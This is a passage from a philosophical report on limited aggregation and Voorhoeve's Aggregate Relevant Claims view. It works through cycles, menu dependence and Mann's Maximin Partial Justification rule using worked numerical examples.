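To apply Sakamoto's ranking to the three options, we need levels of well-being as well as strengths of claims. Let full health be 100, a headache 99.9, a serious injury 90 and death 0, and let the population be the 1,000,101 people with something at stake. If w is 0.2, a unit of well-being below the poverty line counts about 250,000 times as much as a unit above it, so the order of the options depends on where the line falls.

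| Poverty line | Order from best to worst | Verdict given up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Life, Headaches, Injuries | Injuries over Life |
| 95 | Injuries, Life, Headaches | Headaches over Injuries |
| 100 | Headaches, Injuries, Life | Life over Headaches |

With the line at 50, only death falls below it, and no number of injuries could outweigh a life. With the line at 100, everyone not in full health is below it, so every unit at stake counts equally and the ranking is utilitarian.

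A line at 95 suits a defender of ARC best, because it puts Injuries first on the full menu, as ARC does. Saving the life removes a shortfall of 95 and treating the injuries removes one of 500, while the headaches involve no shortfall. But if w stays at 0.2, the same line implies that a single serious injury outweighs any number of headaches, because the weight on the injured person rises as fast as the number of headaches. ARC's supporters wanted this result for a life, but under this ranking they must also accept it for an injury.

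### A sharp break between kinds of claim

One could explicitly build such a break into the ranking by sorting harms into the separate categories that Mann considered, but some nearly identical harms would then fall on opposite sides of the break.

Dale Dorsey defends a break of this kind in *Headaches, Lives and Value* (2009). According to Schönherr's *Still Lives for Headaches* (2017), the break separates harms that interfere with a person's major life projects, such as becoming a philosopher or a trombone player, from harms that do not. This explains why death and disabling migraine fall on one side of the break and a mild headache on the other. It also avoids the implausible view that any extension of life, however short, matters more than any improvement in it.

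Schönherr tests Dorsey's view with a borderline case. Bob's life project is to play the trombone, but headaches brought on by its noise would force him to take up the flute, his second choice. The only way to spare him is to give everyone else headaches that stop just short of interfering with their most important plans. Dorsey's view implies that one should spare Bob, which Schönherr finds plainly wrong. Restricting the view to the loss of every project would imply that one person who loses every project outweighs billions who each lose all but one. Appealing to vagueness about what counts as a life project doesn't answer the objection either, because a month of severe migraines clearly leaves most people's projects intact, and a million people each suffering such a month would still seem worse than Bob's switch to the flute.

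Broome found a gap in the argument that harms form a continuous chain, because an endless series of worsening harms could approach a limit without ever reaching death. Schönherr answers with a finite list that runs from death through severe migraine seven days a week, then six, then five, down to a single minute of barely noticeable headache. Anyone who thinks the chain breaks has to say where on that list the break falls.

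The break also has to depend on a condition, such as death, and not on the size of a loss. Suppose a gain or loss of 2 belonged to a higher category than a gain or loss of 1. One gain of 2 would outweigh any number of losses of 1, and three gains of 2 would outweigh one loss of 1. Those are the steps in the proof with 22 people, so this rule would also produce a cycle.

### Giving up the judgment about headaches

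Norcross argues instead that if "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death. He thinks it would be absurd to hold that everything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches, since one mild ankle sprain is not worse than billions of them. Enough sprains are in turn worse than a broken ankle, and so on up to some severe mutilation that would be worse than a death if enough people suffered it. Someone who rejected only this last step would have to think one person's death worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being.

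A ranking without cycles has to reject some judgment, and there is a good case for rejecting the one about headaches. Each link in the chain compares similar harms, while the headache judgment covers any number of headaches, including numbers too large to picture. As Mann notes, Broome and the philosopher Michael Huemer think the intuitions that make limited aggregation attractive are unreliable. Broome adds in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that moral mistakes never become obvious the way an engineer's do when a bridge falls down. Only theory can reveal them, and mistakes in allocating healthcare may harm millions.

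Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion without the chain of harms. It seems better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five on average. It also seems better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a moderate day-long headache. By transitivity, it is better for one person to die than for five million to have the headache.

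This argument creates a problem for ARC. If the strength of a claim shrinks with the probability of the harm, a person facing a one-in-a-million risk of death has a claim a millionth as strong as the dying person's. The five million claims are then irrelevant, and ARC requires saving one person even though the expected result is five other deaths. If claims depend instead on who will actually die, ARC requires choosing five million headaches over five deaths, even though each of the five million might reasonably prefer the risk to a headache.

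Norcross also points out that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, yet most people don't think it obligatory, even though they gain only convenience from driving faster. In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) calls this sort of comparison dubious. One difference is that drivers share both the convenience and the risk, whereas the person dying in the original case gets nothing from the relief of other people's headaches.

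Someone who keeps the headache judgment can reply that it is firmer than the demand for a ranking. It does not depend on picturing a vast number of headaches, because Voorhoeve's test considers separately whether each sufferer may put her headache before a stranger's life. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also derives partial aggregation from a general way of justifying choices to individuals, so the judgment has support beyond a reaction to one case. Schönherr objects that a person's permission to favour herself gives no reason to an official allocating someone else's treatment. That objection weakens the claim that paraplegia counts against a life more than the claim that headaches don't, since without the permission the headache sufferer would still have to put the stranger's life first.

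Norcross's argument is also addressed to consequentialists, and it assumes that "better than" is transitive. A defender of ARC can accept that assumption, because ARC is a rule about what to choose. A separate argument is needed to show that choices must be transitive too, such as the claim that cyclic choosers are open to money pumps.

Fleurbaey and colleagues show the limits of this reply. They restate their conditions as rules about which options are permissible and require that every menu contain at least one permissible option. If protection for the worst off applies whatever else is available, the conditions still conflict. If it applies only to menus of two options, some rules satisfy all the conditions, but adding contraction consistency brings the conflict back. Two of the three authors find contraction consistency plausible, and the third rejects it.

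## Is it unreasonable for an option that will not be chosen to change the choice?

Although ARC's verdicts are cyclic, it can still select an option from the full menu because its test for relevance makes the choice depend on which options are available.

### ARC on a full menu

In Mann's version of the test for cases where each option helps different people, the chooser compares each claim with the strongest claim that any other option on the menu would satisfy. The chooser then drops the claims that are too weak by comparison and adds up the rest. With a threshold of 1/100, the full menu gives the following results.

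| Option | Strength of each claim | Strongest competing claim | Do the claims count? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 100 | 10 | yes | 100 |
| Injuries | 10 | 100 | yes | 1,000 |
| Headaches | 0.1 | 100 | no | 0 |

ARC selects Injuries. If the dying person can no longer be saved, the headaches compete only with the injuries, so they count again and outweigh them. ARC therefore requires treating the injuries if the chooser could save the dying person and curing the headaches if she could not, though it does not require saving him in either case.

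A longer series can produce several such switches. In the earlier series of Life, Injuries, Sprains and Headaches, the claims have strengths of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 1/20. While Life is available, a claim needs a strength of 5 to count, and ARC selects Injuries. Without Life, a strength of 0.5 is enough, and ARC selects Sprains. If Injuries is also removed, the headaches count too, and ARC selects Headaches. Each time, the chooser loses only an option she was going to reject, yet she has to change her choice.

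A rejected option can change the choice even if it doesn't involve a death. On the menu {Injuries, Headaches}, with the threshold back at 1/100, ARC selects Headaches. If we add an option that would spare one person an injury slightly worse than the others, with a claim of strength 10.5, a headache claim needs a strength of 0.105 to count beside it. The total for Headaches then falls from 100,000 to 0, and ARC selects Injuries. A million people lose their relief because the chooser could have helped the person with the slightly worse injury, who gets nothing. The drop is this sharp only because the headache claims were exactly at the threshold, but for any threshold, some possible claims will be exactly at it.

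### The charge of irrationality

Norcross thinks this kind of dependence discredits the idea of relevance. In an example of his that Kelleher discusses, an agent can save one life, prevent 1,000 people from losing both arms, or prevent a million people from breaking a leg. A broken leg is relevant to the loss of both arms but not to a death, and the numbers are large enough to produce a cycle. Norcross supposes for the sake of argument that the agent may do any of the three, and that she sets out to save the life. A tree then falls across the path to the people about to break their legs. Only the life and the arms remain, and 1,000 pairs of arms outweigh one life, so it is now wrong for her to carry on, even though the tree blocked a path she was not going to take.

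The example needs a small change to fit ARC, which never permitted her to save the life. She instead sets out to save the arms, and the tree blocks the path to the dying person. ARC then requires her to turn back from the people whose arms she was about to save and go to the people with the broken legs. This seems at least as strange as Norcross's version.

David Lefkowitz argues that the chance to prevent a harm gives an agent both a reason to prevent it and a second-order reason to leave irrelevant harms out of her deliberation. An agent who could save a life would then exclude the broken legs from the start, and a tree on the path to them would make no difference. Kelleher replies that the agent also has a second-order reason to consider the broken legs, because they are relevant to the lost arms, and that Lefkowitz does not explain why the reason to ignore them should prevail. Even on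 Lefkowitz's account, a tree on the path to the dying person would bring the broken legs back into consideration.

Kelleher prefers to accept Norcross's consequence. He imagines three Scrabble players, Anne, Bill and Clara. In a thousand games against each opponent, Anne has always beaten Bill, Bill has always beaten Clara, and Clara has always beaten Anne. All three are to meet in a final, and you have promised your uncle to place the wisest bet for him. No bet is wisest, so you draw a name from a hat and get Anne. Then the organizers disqualify Bill. You must now bet on Clara, because she always beats Anne, although you were not going to bet on Bill and a bet on Anne was permissible before. Kelleher sees nothing bizarre in this. He quotes Broome, who denies that betterness can be cyclic but writes that "cycles may occur in what one ought to choose".

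The Scrabble case shows that Norcross's pattern is not absurd in itself. But the pattern is easy to accept there because Bill's presence affects Anne's chances. Bill always beats Clara, so when he leaves, Clara's chances improve and a bet on Anne is worth less. The headaches, by contrast, hurt just as much whether or not the chooser could save a dying person, so a defender of ARC has to point to something else that changes.

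### Information and respect

Voorhoeve considers two more specific objections, similar to ones that Norcross, Parfit and Halstead have raised. His example involves one death, 1,000 cases of paraplegia and a billion severed fingers. Under ARC, the chooser should prevent the paraplegias if preventing the death is also an option, and the severed fingers if it is not.

Suppose she knows that she can prevent the paraplegias or save the fingers, but does not know whether she could prevent the death instead. Since the right choice depends on this, ARC implies that she should make some effort to find out. Yet she already knows that she will not prevent the death, whatever she learns, so it seems puzzling to investigate whether she could.

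The other objection concerns the reason for the switch. Suppose she plans to save the fingers and then discovers she could save the dying person. According to ARC, respect for what he has at stake now requires her to prevent the paraplegias. But he dies anyway, and it is other people who gain from this respect. If she owes him respect, one would expect her to owe him help, or at least something that makes a difference to him.

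Voorhoeve answers both objections with a case about a promise, a type of case that Frances Kamm first analysed in 1985. A government with overcrowded camps asks for volunteers to house asylum seekers for several months. A woman with a spare room could do a great deal of good by taking someone in, but it would disrupt her life and intrude on her privacy, so she is morally free to refuse. She decides to go on living alone. Then an acquaintance asks if he can stay for a few months. She once stayed with him for about as long and promised to return the favour. She may not break that promise just to protect her privacy, but she may break it to house an asylum seeker. If she has to give up her privacy anyway, she would rather do the greater good, so she takes in the asylum seeker.

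The acquaintance's request changes what she does even though she turns it down. If she vaguely remembered an email from him, she ought to look for it, even if she knew she would refuse whatever he had asked. She does not keep her promise, but she respects it by giving up the one thing it rules out, staying alone for her own comfort. Voorhoeve says the same about the dying person. His claim rules out saving a multitude from a trivial loss instead of him, but it does not rule out saving many people from a serious one. The chooser respects his claim by finding out what, if anything, it rules out and avoiding that.

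This is a good answer to the objection about information. Learning that an option is available can be useful because it affects the choice between two others, as in the ordinary case of the woman's email. ARC does not specify how much effort the chooser should spend on finding out which options are available, since Voorhoeve applies it only to choices whose outcomes are certain. But any rule would need an account of uncertainty to specify this.

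### How far the analogy goes

The woman's choices form a cycle with the same structure as ARC's verdicts. She would choose living alone over housing an asylum seeker, housing an asylum seeker over housing the acquaintance, and housing the acquaintance over living alone. Living alone corresponds to Headaches, housing an asylum seeker to Injuries, and housing the acquaintance to Life. But morality's demands on her are much weaker than ARC's, as a comparison of the larger and smaller menus shows.

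| | All three options | Without the acquaintance, or without Life |
|---|---|---|
| What the woman may do | house the asylum seeker or the acquaintance | house the asylum seeker or live alone |
| What ARC permits | Injuries | Headaches |

The woman may house the asylum seeker on either menu. She switches only because she prefers her privacy when morality allows her to keep it. Her choices violate contraction consistency, but the moral rule behind them does not, because every act it permits on the larger menu is still permissible when the acquaintance drops out. The rule violates only Sen's property beta, since living alone and housing the asylum seeker are both permissible on the smaller menu, but only housing the asylum seeker is permissible on the larger one.

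ARC, by contrast, requires treating the injuries on the full menu and forbids it once Life is unavailable. The case would match this only if the woman had a duty to live alone that lapsed when the acquaintance wrote to her. Few people would find that as natural as Voorhoeve's version.

Parfit himself had defended a kind of menu dependence. Parfit (1996) used the following example in *Acts and Outcomes* against an argument by David Boonin-Vail. You can either save a stranger's arm at great cost to yourself or do nothing. Saving the arm is the better choice, although you are not obliged to make it. Now suppose you could also save both of the stranger's arms at the same cost. It would then be wrong to save only one, while doing nothing would still be permissible. Since acting wrongly is worse than acting permissibly, doing nothing has become a better choice than saving one arm.

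This can happen even when the agent is not avoiding a great sacrifice. That matters for ARC, because a health official who allocates public money makes no sacrifice. In Parfit's other example, a woman can have a child with a mild disability or have no child, and Parfit thinks that she may do either. If she could also have the same child without the disability, it would be wrong to have the child with it, but she could still permissibly have no child. Her reason for having no child need not be to avoid a sacrifice.

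So an option that someone will not choose can change the moral status of the others, even when nobody is avoiding a sacrifice. But in both of Parfit's examples, and in the spare room case, the extra option only makes a previously permissible act wrong. Removing it never makes a permissible act wrong, so none of these cases violates contraction consistency. They also differ from ARC in who loses by the switch. The woman gives up her own privacy, whereas the official who switches from Headaches to Injuries withdraws relief from a million people whose claims would otherwise have been decisive.

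### Describing the options more finely

An example from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) is closer to what ARC does. A dinner guest would like an apple from the fruit basket. She takes one if there are two, but nothing if there is only one, because it would be rude to take the last apple. This violates contraction consistency, since removing an apple she was never going to eat makes it rude to take the one she would have chosen.

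Nobody would call the guest irrational. Sen concluded that a set of choices is consistent or inconsistent only in relation to something beyond the choices, such as the chooser's aims or values. The guest's choices would seem contradictory to an observer who recorded only which apples she took, but she follows the same rule of manners every time.

One can express this by describing her options in more detail. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two apples, and there is nothing inconsistent about being willing to do the second and unwilling to do the first. Voorhoeve's labels for relevant and irrelevant claims do the same for ARC. Drawing on Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), he argues that the principles of rational choice concern how choices should relate to values and do not dictate which values to hold. To test a moral view against those principles, one must therefore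 describe the options by the characteristics that the view treats as grounds for choice. With the labels added, the two verdicts that seemed to conflict become:

From {Life (relevant), Injuries (relevant), Headaches (irrelevant)}, choose Injuries (relevant).

From {Injuries (relevant), Headaches (relevant)}, choose Headaches (relevant).

The smaller menu contains a different version of Headaches, so it is no longer the larger menu with Life removed. Contraction consistency applies only when one menu contains the other, so the two verdicts do not violate it. Mann finds this reply to the charge of inconsistency convincing, but she rejects ARC's way of deciding relevance for the whole menu at once, because of other counterexamples.

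The reply needs an explanation of why relevance should affect how good an option is. Voorhoeve mentions two explanations that would suit someone who wants choices to follow the goodness of outcomes. Passing over a strong claim for the sake of irrelevant ones could be bad in itself. Alternatively, satisfying the greatest sum of relevant claims could always be better than satisfying any number of irrelevant ones.

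Parfit's treatment of his own examples has a similar effect. He distinguishes "better than" from "a better choice than, relative to a certain set of alternatives", and takes both relations to be transitive. Doing nothing can then be a better choice than saving one arm relative to one set and a worse choice relative to another, even if there is only one way of doing nothing. For ARC, it makes little practical difference whether the label goes on the option or on the comparison, because the difference it marks has to be justified either way.

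### What limits redescription

Redescribing options without limit can make any rule satisfy contraction consistency, just as it can remove any cycle. If each option's description named its menu, no two menus would share an option, and even a rule that picked at random would satisfy the condition.

Voorhoeve's labels are much more economical. In the simple cases that ARC covers, whether a claim counts depends on only one fact about the menu, the strength of its strongest claim. That claim is always relevant, and the claims of every weaker option are measured against it. Removing an option that does not contain the strongest claim therefore leaves the totals of the remaining options unchanged, and if the removed option was not the one selected, the choice stays the same. For example, ARC still selects Injuries when Headaches is removed from the full menu. So even on the plain description of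 the options, ARC violates contraction consistency only when the removed option contained the strongest claim. In effect, ARC has one set of scores for each possible strongest claim, which is far fewer than one for each menu.

This makes ARC testable in a way that a rule with unlimited labels is not. Someone who chose Injuries from {Life, Injuries, Headaches} and switched to Life when Headaches disappeared would not be following ARC, however finely she described her options. But the fact that a rule needs few labels does not justify them. A rule could require curing the headaches if the menu has an even number of options and treating the injuries if it has an odd number. It would need only two labels, "even" and "odd", and it would also pass Voorhoeve's test if a person sincerely treated the number of options as a ground for choice. Voorhoeve could fairly say that such a person is consistent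 and merely has foolish values, but then passing his test gives ARC little support.

Broome's own test is stricter. It treats two outcomes as distinct only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one. He applies it to Maurice, whose preferences look cyclic. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. To escape the charge of intransitivity, he must distinguish staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering from staying at home when he could not. Broome's test allows this only if the apparent cowardice really gives him a reason to prefer one to the other. The number of options on a menu is not such a reason, so the even-and-odd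 rule fails the test. Whether ARC passes depends on whether curing headaches really is worse when one could save a life.

Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's defence does not solve the problems that his cyclic pattern of choice creates, including the threat of a money pump and doubts about the rationale for ignoring weak claims. She notes that the defence does supply at least one best option in every feasible menu. A feasible menu cannot contain both the relevant and the irrelevant version of one option, because the strongest claim on the menu would settle which version was available.

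Voorhoeve accepts that the two versions can never appear in the same choice. He still ranks Headaches (relevant) above Headaches (irrelevant), because they are at opposite ends of his transitive order. He admits that this judgment is unusual but sees nothing incoherent in it. Someone who thinks that a preference is only a disposition to choose would have a more serious objection, since no choice could ever express this judgment.

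The objection is weaker on other views of preference, because people often compare things they could never choose between. For example, it is worse for the woman with the spare room to live alone after her acquaintance has asked her to keep her promise than to live alone when nobody has asked, though the two could never be on the same menu. But choices can't support a comparison that they can't reveal, so the ranking of the two versions depends entirely on the reason for giving headaches no weight when someone is dying.

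Privitera challenges that reason in a passage that *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (van Gils 2019) quotes. With two options, a person with a headache is supposed to withdraw her claim so that the dying person can get help. On the full menu, her withdrawal does not help him, because if all the headache sufferers withdrew, the chooser would treat the injured people rather than him. She does not have to withdraw for the injured people, because her claim is relevant to theirs. Privitera concludes that we cannot expect the headache sufferers to withdraw, and so cannot infer that the chooser must treat the injuries.

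Van Gils cannot think of a satisfactory rebuttal and suggests that Voorhoeve restrict the rule to choices between two groups. He adds that this would limit the scope of Voorhoeve's test for relevance without showing the test to be false. The restriction would also remove the problem of unchosen options, but it would make the rule much less useful. A public health manager choosing among three programmes would get no guidance from the rule, even though it gives a verdict on each pair.

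Harney and Khawaja (2022), in *How to Assess Claims in Multiple-Option Choice Sets*, suggest in a note that a method for aggregating competing claims on larger menus could resolve Privitera's objection. They themselves study how large menus affect a single person's claim. In one example, two patients, Ann and Beth, need scarce drugs. If Ann gets the better drug, she lives for 70 years and Beth for 50. If Beth gets it, Ann lives for 50 years and Beth for 60. Ann has 20 years at stake and Beth has 10, so Ann has the stronger claim.

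Now suppose Beth could safely take both drugs. She would then live for 65 years and Ann for 40. Giving Ann the better drug now leaves Beth worse off than she would be under either alternative. Giving it to Beth leaves Ann worse off than she could have been, but better off than if Beth took both. On a view that Harney and Khawaja develop from Michael Otsuka's work, the third option therefore strengthens Beth's claim to the better drug and weakens Ann's. If the effect is large enough, Beth should get the better drug, even though nobody proposes to give her both. Harney and Khawaja reject the details of this view, but they agree that one must assess claims against the whole menu.

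This is some independent support for letting unchosen options matter. It is not enough to support ARC, because the third option changes how well or badly Ann and Beth themselves could have done. The option of saving a dying stranger does not change how well the headache sufferers could have done, so if it makes their claims irrelevant, the reason must be what the chooser owes the stranger.

Voorhoeve's appeal to respect can supply part of that reason. If it is disrespectful to pass over a dying person in order to cure headaches, it is disrespectful no matter who would be helped instead. Likewise, the woman with the spare room owes it to her acquaintance not to live alone for her own comfort, even though he gains nothing when she houses someone else. So the defender of ARC can answer Privitera that curing the headaches is wrong because of how the chooser would be treating the dying person.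 This answer does not require the headache sufferers to stand aside, or assume that he would be helped if they did.

But this answer does not fully justify ARC. It explains why the chooser may not select Headaches, while under ARC the headaches have no weight even in a comparison with the injuries. Mann thinks it equally plausible that respect for the dying person only requires the chooser to give the headaches no weight against his claim. The difference need not affect the choice in the three-option example. If the chooser first excludes Headaches out of respect, Injuries still wins against Life. But the difference can matter when a single option would both treat serious injuries and cure headaches. The chooser could select that option over Life because of the injuries alone. Under ARC, she still could not count the headaches when comparing it with another option that treats injuries, even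 though counting them there would neither make the dying person worse off nor weigh them against his life.

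## Which rules can pick an option from a cycle?

Under ARC, a claim either counts for the whole menu or does not count at all. Under the rival view, pairwise relevance, a claim can count in an option's favour when the option is compared with one alternative but not when it is compared with another. Mann, who calls this "binary relevance", argues that anyone drawn to limited aggregation should accept it. Her first argument uses a menu on which the pairwise verdicts do not form a cycle.

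| Option | What it does |
|---|---|
| Life | saves one person from death |
| More Injuries | saves 1,000 people from serious injury |
| Mixed | saves 999 people from serious injury and 1,000,000 from a headache |

With the same strengths as before (100 for a life, 10 for an injury and 0.1 for a headache) and a threshold of 1/100, the pairwise totals are:

More Injuries against Life: 10,000 to 100

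Mixed against Life: 9,990 to 100

Mixed against More Injuries: 109,990 to 10,000

Mixed beats Life even though the headaches have no weight in that comparison, because 999 injuries alone outweigh one life. The headaches count in full against More Injuries, adding 100,000 in Mixed's favor. Mixed is therefore unbeaten, meaning that no other option on the menu beats it pairwise.

ARC still rejects Mixed. The claim to life makes the headaches irrelevant to the whole choice, which leaves totals of 100 for saving the life, 10,000 for More Injuries and 9,990 for Mixed, so ARC selects More Injuries. A million people keep their headaches so that one more person can avoid an injury, because ARC considers the claim of a dying person whom neither of these options would save. Mann thinks that once the injuries have ruled out saving the life, we naturally let the headaches help us choose between the two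 remaining options.

A defender of ARC could look for a more generous test of relevance that counts the headaches on this menu. Mann replies that the mistake is testing relevance for the whole menu at once, and a second menu supports her. Suppose the options are to save the life, to treat nine injuries, or to treat eight injuries and cure the million headaches. Saving the life beats the other two by 100 to 90 and 100 to 80. If the headaches counted throughout, the last option would score 100,080 and win, which is the kind of result ARC was meant to prevent. But the claims have the same strengths on both menus, so a global test that looks only at strengths must count the headaches on both or on neither, and it gives the wrong result on one of them.

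Voorhoeve restricted ARC to simpler options than Mixed, so the example is an objection only to extending his rule. But as Tomlin pointed out, the rule doesn't have much practical use unless it is extended.

### Which claim does an option satisfy?

Mann's other argument concerns people who could end up at more than two levels of well-being. Her case, Apocalyptic Life for Headaches, involves one person, x, and a million others, the ys. She puts life with a headache at 99. This report uses 99.9 instead, which gives a headache claim the same strength as before.

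| Option | x | Each y |
|---|---|---|
| Save x | 100 | 99.9 |
| Cure the headaches | 0 | 100 |
| Help nobody | 0 | 0 |

The first two options are the familiar choice between Life and Headaches. Nobody would choose the third, and its availability seems to give no reason to let x die. But each y could end up at any of three levels, so applying ARC requires a way to determine which claim an option satisfies.

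One could measure each claim from the lowest level at which the person might end up. Saving x then satisfies one claim of strength 100 and a million of strength 99.9, for a total of 99,900,100. Curing the headaches satisfies a million claims of strength 100, for a total of 100,000,000. All these claims are relevant, so ARC requires curing the headaches and letting x die.

The chooser could avoid this by first discarding Pareto-dominated options, which would remove Help nobody. Mann responds by adding one more person, who will be in full health if x and the ys all die and will otherwise have a headache. Then no option is Pareto-dominated, and the chooser again cures the headaches. A defender of ARC might accept this result, arguing that the ys' lives are at stake. But if someone asks the chooser why she cured the headaches instead of saving x, she can say only that each y is slightly better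 off, an answer that supporters of ARC reject when there are two options.

A second proposal divides each person's gain into steps, from each possible level to the next. Curing the headaches then satisfies two claims for each y, one to live with a headache and one to lose the headache. The second claim is too weak to count, so ARC saves x. This proposal fails when x has many possible levels. Suppose the chooser can either cure the headaches or bring x to any whole-number level from 1 to 100. Restoring x to full health now satisfies a hundred separate claims of strength 1, so the loss of a life never counts as a single large claim. A headache claim is a tenth as strong as each of these, so it counts, and curing the headaches wins by 100,000 to 100.

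Brown measures from the other end. On this version, a person suffers a harm if she ends up worse off than she could have been, and the chooser minimizes the sum of relevant harms. Saving x leaves each y with a harm of only 0.1, which is irrelevant, so the rule saves x. But Mann shows that this version can also go wrong. Her example needs slightly different figures at a threshold of 1/100:

| Option | x | Each of a million ys |
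|---|---|---|
| A | 9.99999 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 99.5 |
| C | 100 | 0 |

Between A and B, x has a hundred-thousandth of a unit at stake and each y has half a unit, so the chooser should clearly pick A. When C is also available, x's harm under A grows to 90.00001, because x could have been in full health. The ys' harms of 0.5 under B are now irrelevant, so the chooser picks B, which has the smaller total of relevant harm (90 against 90.00001). A million people each lose half a unit so that x can get an imperceptible benefit.

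In a pairwise comparison each person has at most two levels, so we never have to decide where to measure from. Save x and Cure the headaches both beat Help nobody, and Save x beats Cure the headaches just as Life beats Headaches, so Save x is unbeaten. Pairwise comparison also finds an unbeaten option in each of the other two cases, and it is the option that seems right. Mann's examples do not rule out every other way of defining a global claim, but she doubts that any would avoid this kind of trouble, because what an option does for someone depends on what we compare it with. For example, saving x spares the ys' lives if the alternative is helping nobody, but leaves them with headaches if the alternative is curing them.

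### Rules that use only wins and losses

If a claim counts only against particular alternatives, an option has no single total for the whole menu. Mann calls such reasons "binary contrastive", meaning that they are reasons to choose X rather than Y, not reasons to choose X from everything available. A further rule then has to turn the pairwise verdicts into a choice.

The obvious rule is to choose an unbeaten option. The chooser compares every pair, crosses out each option that loses to another, and picks from what is left. This works on the menu with Mixed, but on {Life, Injuries, Headaches} she crosses out all three options.

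Brown surveys several precise interpretations of the Close Enough View, finds problems with them and proposes a new one. Brown handles cycles with a rule called transitive closure maximization. If a chain of options leads from X to Y, with each option at least as choiceworthy as the next, the rule counts X as at least as choiceworthy as Y, even if Y beats X directly. It then permits every option that is at least as choiceworthy as all the others in this extended sense.

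In the three-option example, Injuries beats Life and Life beats Headaches, so a chain leads from Injuries to Headaches. Similar chains lead from Headaches to Life and from Life to Injuries. Every option therefore counts as at least as choiceworthy as every other, so the rule permits all three.

Brown gives two arguments for this result. The first is that the options in such a cycle are morally on a par, since each beats one alternative and loses to another. The second uses Expansion Consistency, the principle that if a rule permits A from some menu, it must also permit any option on that menu that is at least as choiceworthy as A in a direct comparison. A rule that satisfies this principle and permits Injuries must also permit Headaches, which beats Injuries, and then Life, which beats Headaches. So it permits either the whole cycle or none of it.

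Mann answers that the options are plainly not on a par, because curing the headaches seems as wrong here as when Life is the only alternative. This is reasonable if one starts from the judgment about headaches, and few people would accept limited aggregation without that judgment. But it requires giving up Expansion Consistency. Someone who rejects contraction consistency in cycles has already accepted that the winner of a two-option choice may lose its advantage on a larger menu, so giving up Expansion Consistency as well is a smaller concession for her than it would be for a utilitarian.

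Another disadvantage of Brown's rule is that it can permit a Pareto-dominated option when there are ties. For example, a fourth option that would treat ten of the hundred injured people has a total of 100, which ties with Life's. A chain then runs from this option through Life and Headaches to Injuries, so the rule permits it. But Injuries Pareto-dominates it, because Injuries would treat the same ten people and ninety more.

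The Schwartz set excludes this option. A group of options is undominated if no option outside it beats any option inside it. The Schwartz set consists of all the options in undominated groups that contain no smaller undominated group. Here it is {Life, Injuries, Headaches}. The fourth option ties with one of these and loses to the other two, so the chooser can set it aside.

On the original menu, however, the Schwartz set contains all three options, because each option loses to another and any two include one that loses to the third. The Schwartz set can also include Pareto-dominated options. Suppose the fourth option would instead treat 200 injured people, including the original hundred. This option Pareto-dominates Injuries, but Injuries stays in the set because it beats Life, which beats Headaches, which beats treating the 200.

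A stricter test from voting theory does remove Injuries. It discards X if some Y beats X and everything that beats Y also beats X. Treating 200 people beats Injuries, and only Headaches beats treating 200 people. Headaches also beats Injuries, so the test discards Injuries. But it discards nothing from the original menu either. No rule that uses only wins and losses can separate those three options without drawing lots, because each has one win and one loss. A rule that forbids Headaches and permits Injuries has to use some other fact about the comparisons.

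### How badly an option loses

The chooser could also subtract the losing total from the winning total to get the margin of each defeat, then pick the option with the narrowest defeat. Mann calculates these margins in the three-option example.

| Defeated option | Beaten by | Totals | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Injuries | 1,000 to 100 | 900 |
| Injuries | Headaches | 100,000 to 1,000 | 99,000 |
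| Headaches | Life | 100 to 0 | 100 |

Headaches has both the narrowest defeat and the widest victory, so a rule based on margins would pick it. The rule gives the wrong result because Headaches loses to a single claim, and the margin of defeat cannot exceed that claim's strength. Mann considers this the most serious of the three defeats, since the headaches give no reason to prefer curing them to saving the life.

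Comparing ratios avoids that result but has a different fault. Life loses by 10 to 1, Injuries by 100 to 1, and Headaches by 100 to nothing, so a rule that selects the option that loses by the lowest ratio would select Life. If the number of headaches is reduced to 50,000, their total falls to 5,000, Injuries loses by only 5 to 1, and the rule selects Injuries. The number of headaches would therefore determine whether the chooser saves the dying person or treats the injured people, even though she cures no headaches in either case.

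Mann looks only at the losing side. She asks what the chooser could still say for an option against the one that beats it. If she saves the life, she can point out that one person would have died had she chosen Injuries. That claim of 100 is relevant to the injuries, though not enough to outweigh them. Mann calls the combined weight of such claims the option's "partial justification". The figures for the three options are:

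Life, against Injuries: 100

Injuries, against Headaches: 1,000

Headaches, against Life: 0

Injuries has the greatest partial justification, so Mann selects it. Adding headaches doesn't change any of these figures. The number of headaches affects only whether Headaches beats Injuries, and the chooser treats the injuries either way.

On larger menus an option can lose to several others. Mann's full rule, Maximin Partial Justification, deals with this in five steps.

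1. If any option is unbeaten, choose it. If several are, choose any of them.
2. If every option loses to another, keep only the Schwartz set.
3. For each remaining option X, and each remaining option that beats X, add up the strengths of X's claims that are relevant in that comparison. The sum is X's partial justification relative to the option that beats it.
4. Take the smallest of X's partial justifications.
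5. Choose the option whose smallest partial justification is greatest.

Mann illustrates the rule with six options, each of which helps different people. The figures below use the same strengths as before.

| Option | Loses to | Smallest partial justification |
|---|---|---|
| Save one life | 100 injuries, 200 injuries | 100 |
| Treat 100 injuries | 200 injuries, 1,000,000 headaches, 2,000,000 headaches | 1,000 |
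| Treat 200 injuries | 1,000,000 headaches, 2,000,000 headaches | 2,000 |
| Cure 1,000,000 headaches | 2,000,000 headaches, one life | 0 |
| Cure 2,000,000 headaches | one life | 0 |
| Cure one headache | all the others | set aside at step 2 |

The rule selects treating 200 injuries. Step 4 affects this result by using each option's smallest figure. Curing one million headaches loses both to curing two million and to saving the life, and its partial justification against curing two million is 100,000. If the rule used each option's largest figure instead, it would select curing one million headaches. It would not select curing two million, which loses only to saving the life, against which its claims have no weight. By taking the smallest figure, Mann avoids rewarding an option for having an additional defeat.

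### Does the rule bring global relevance back?

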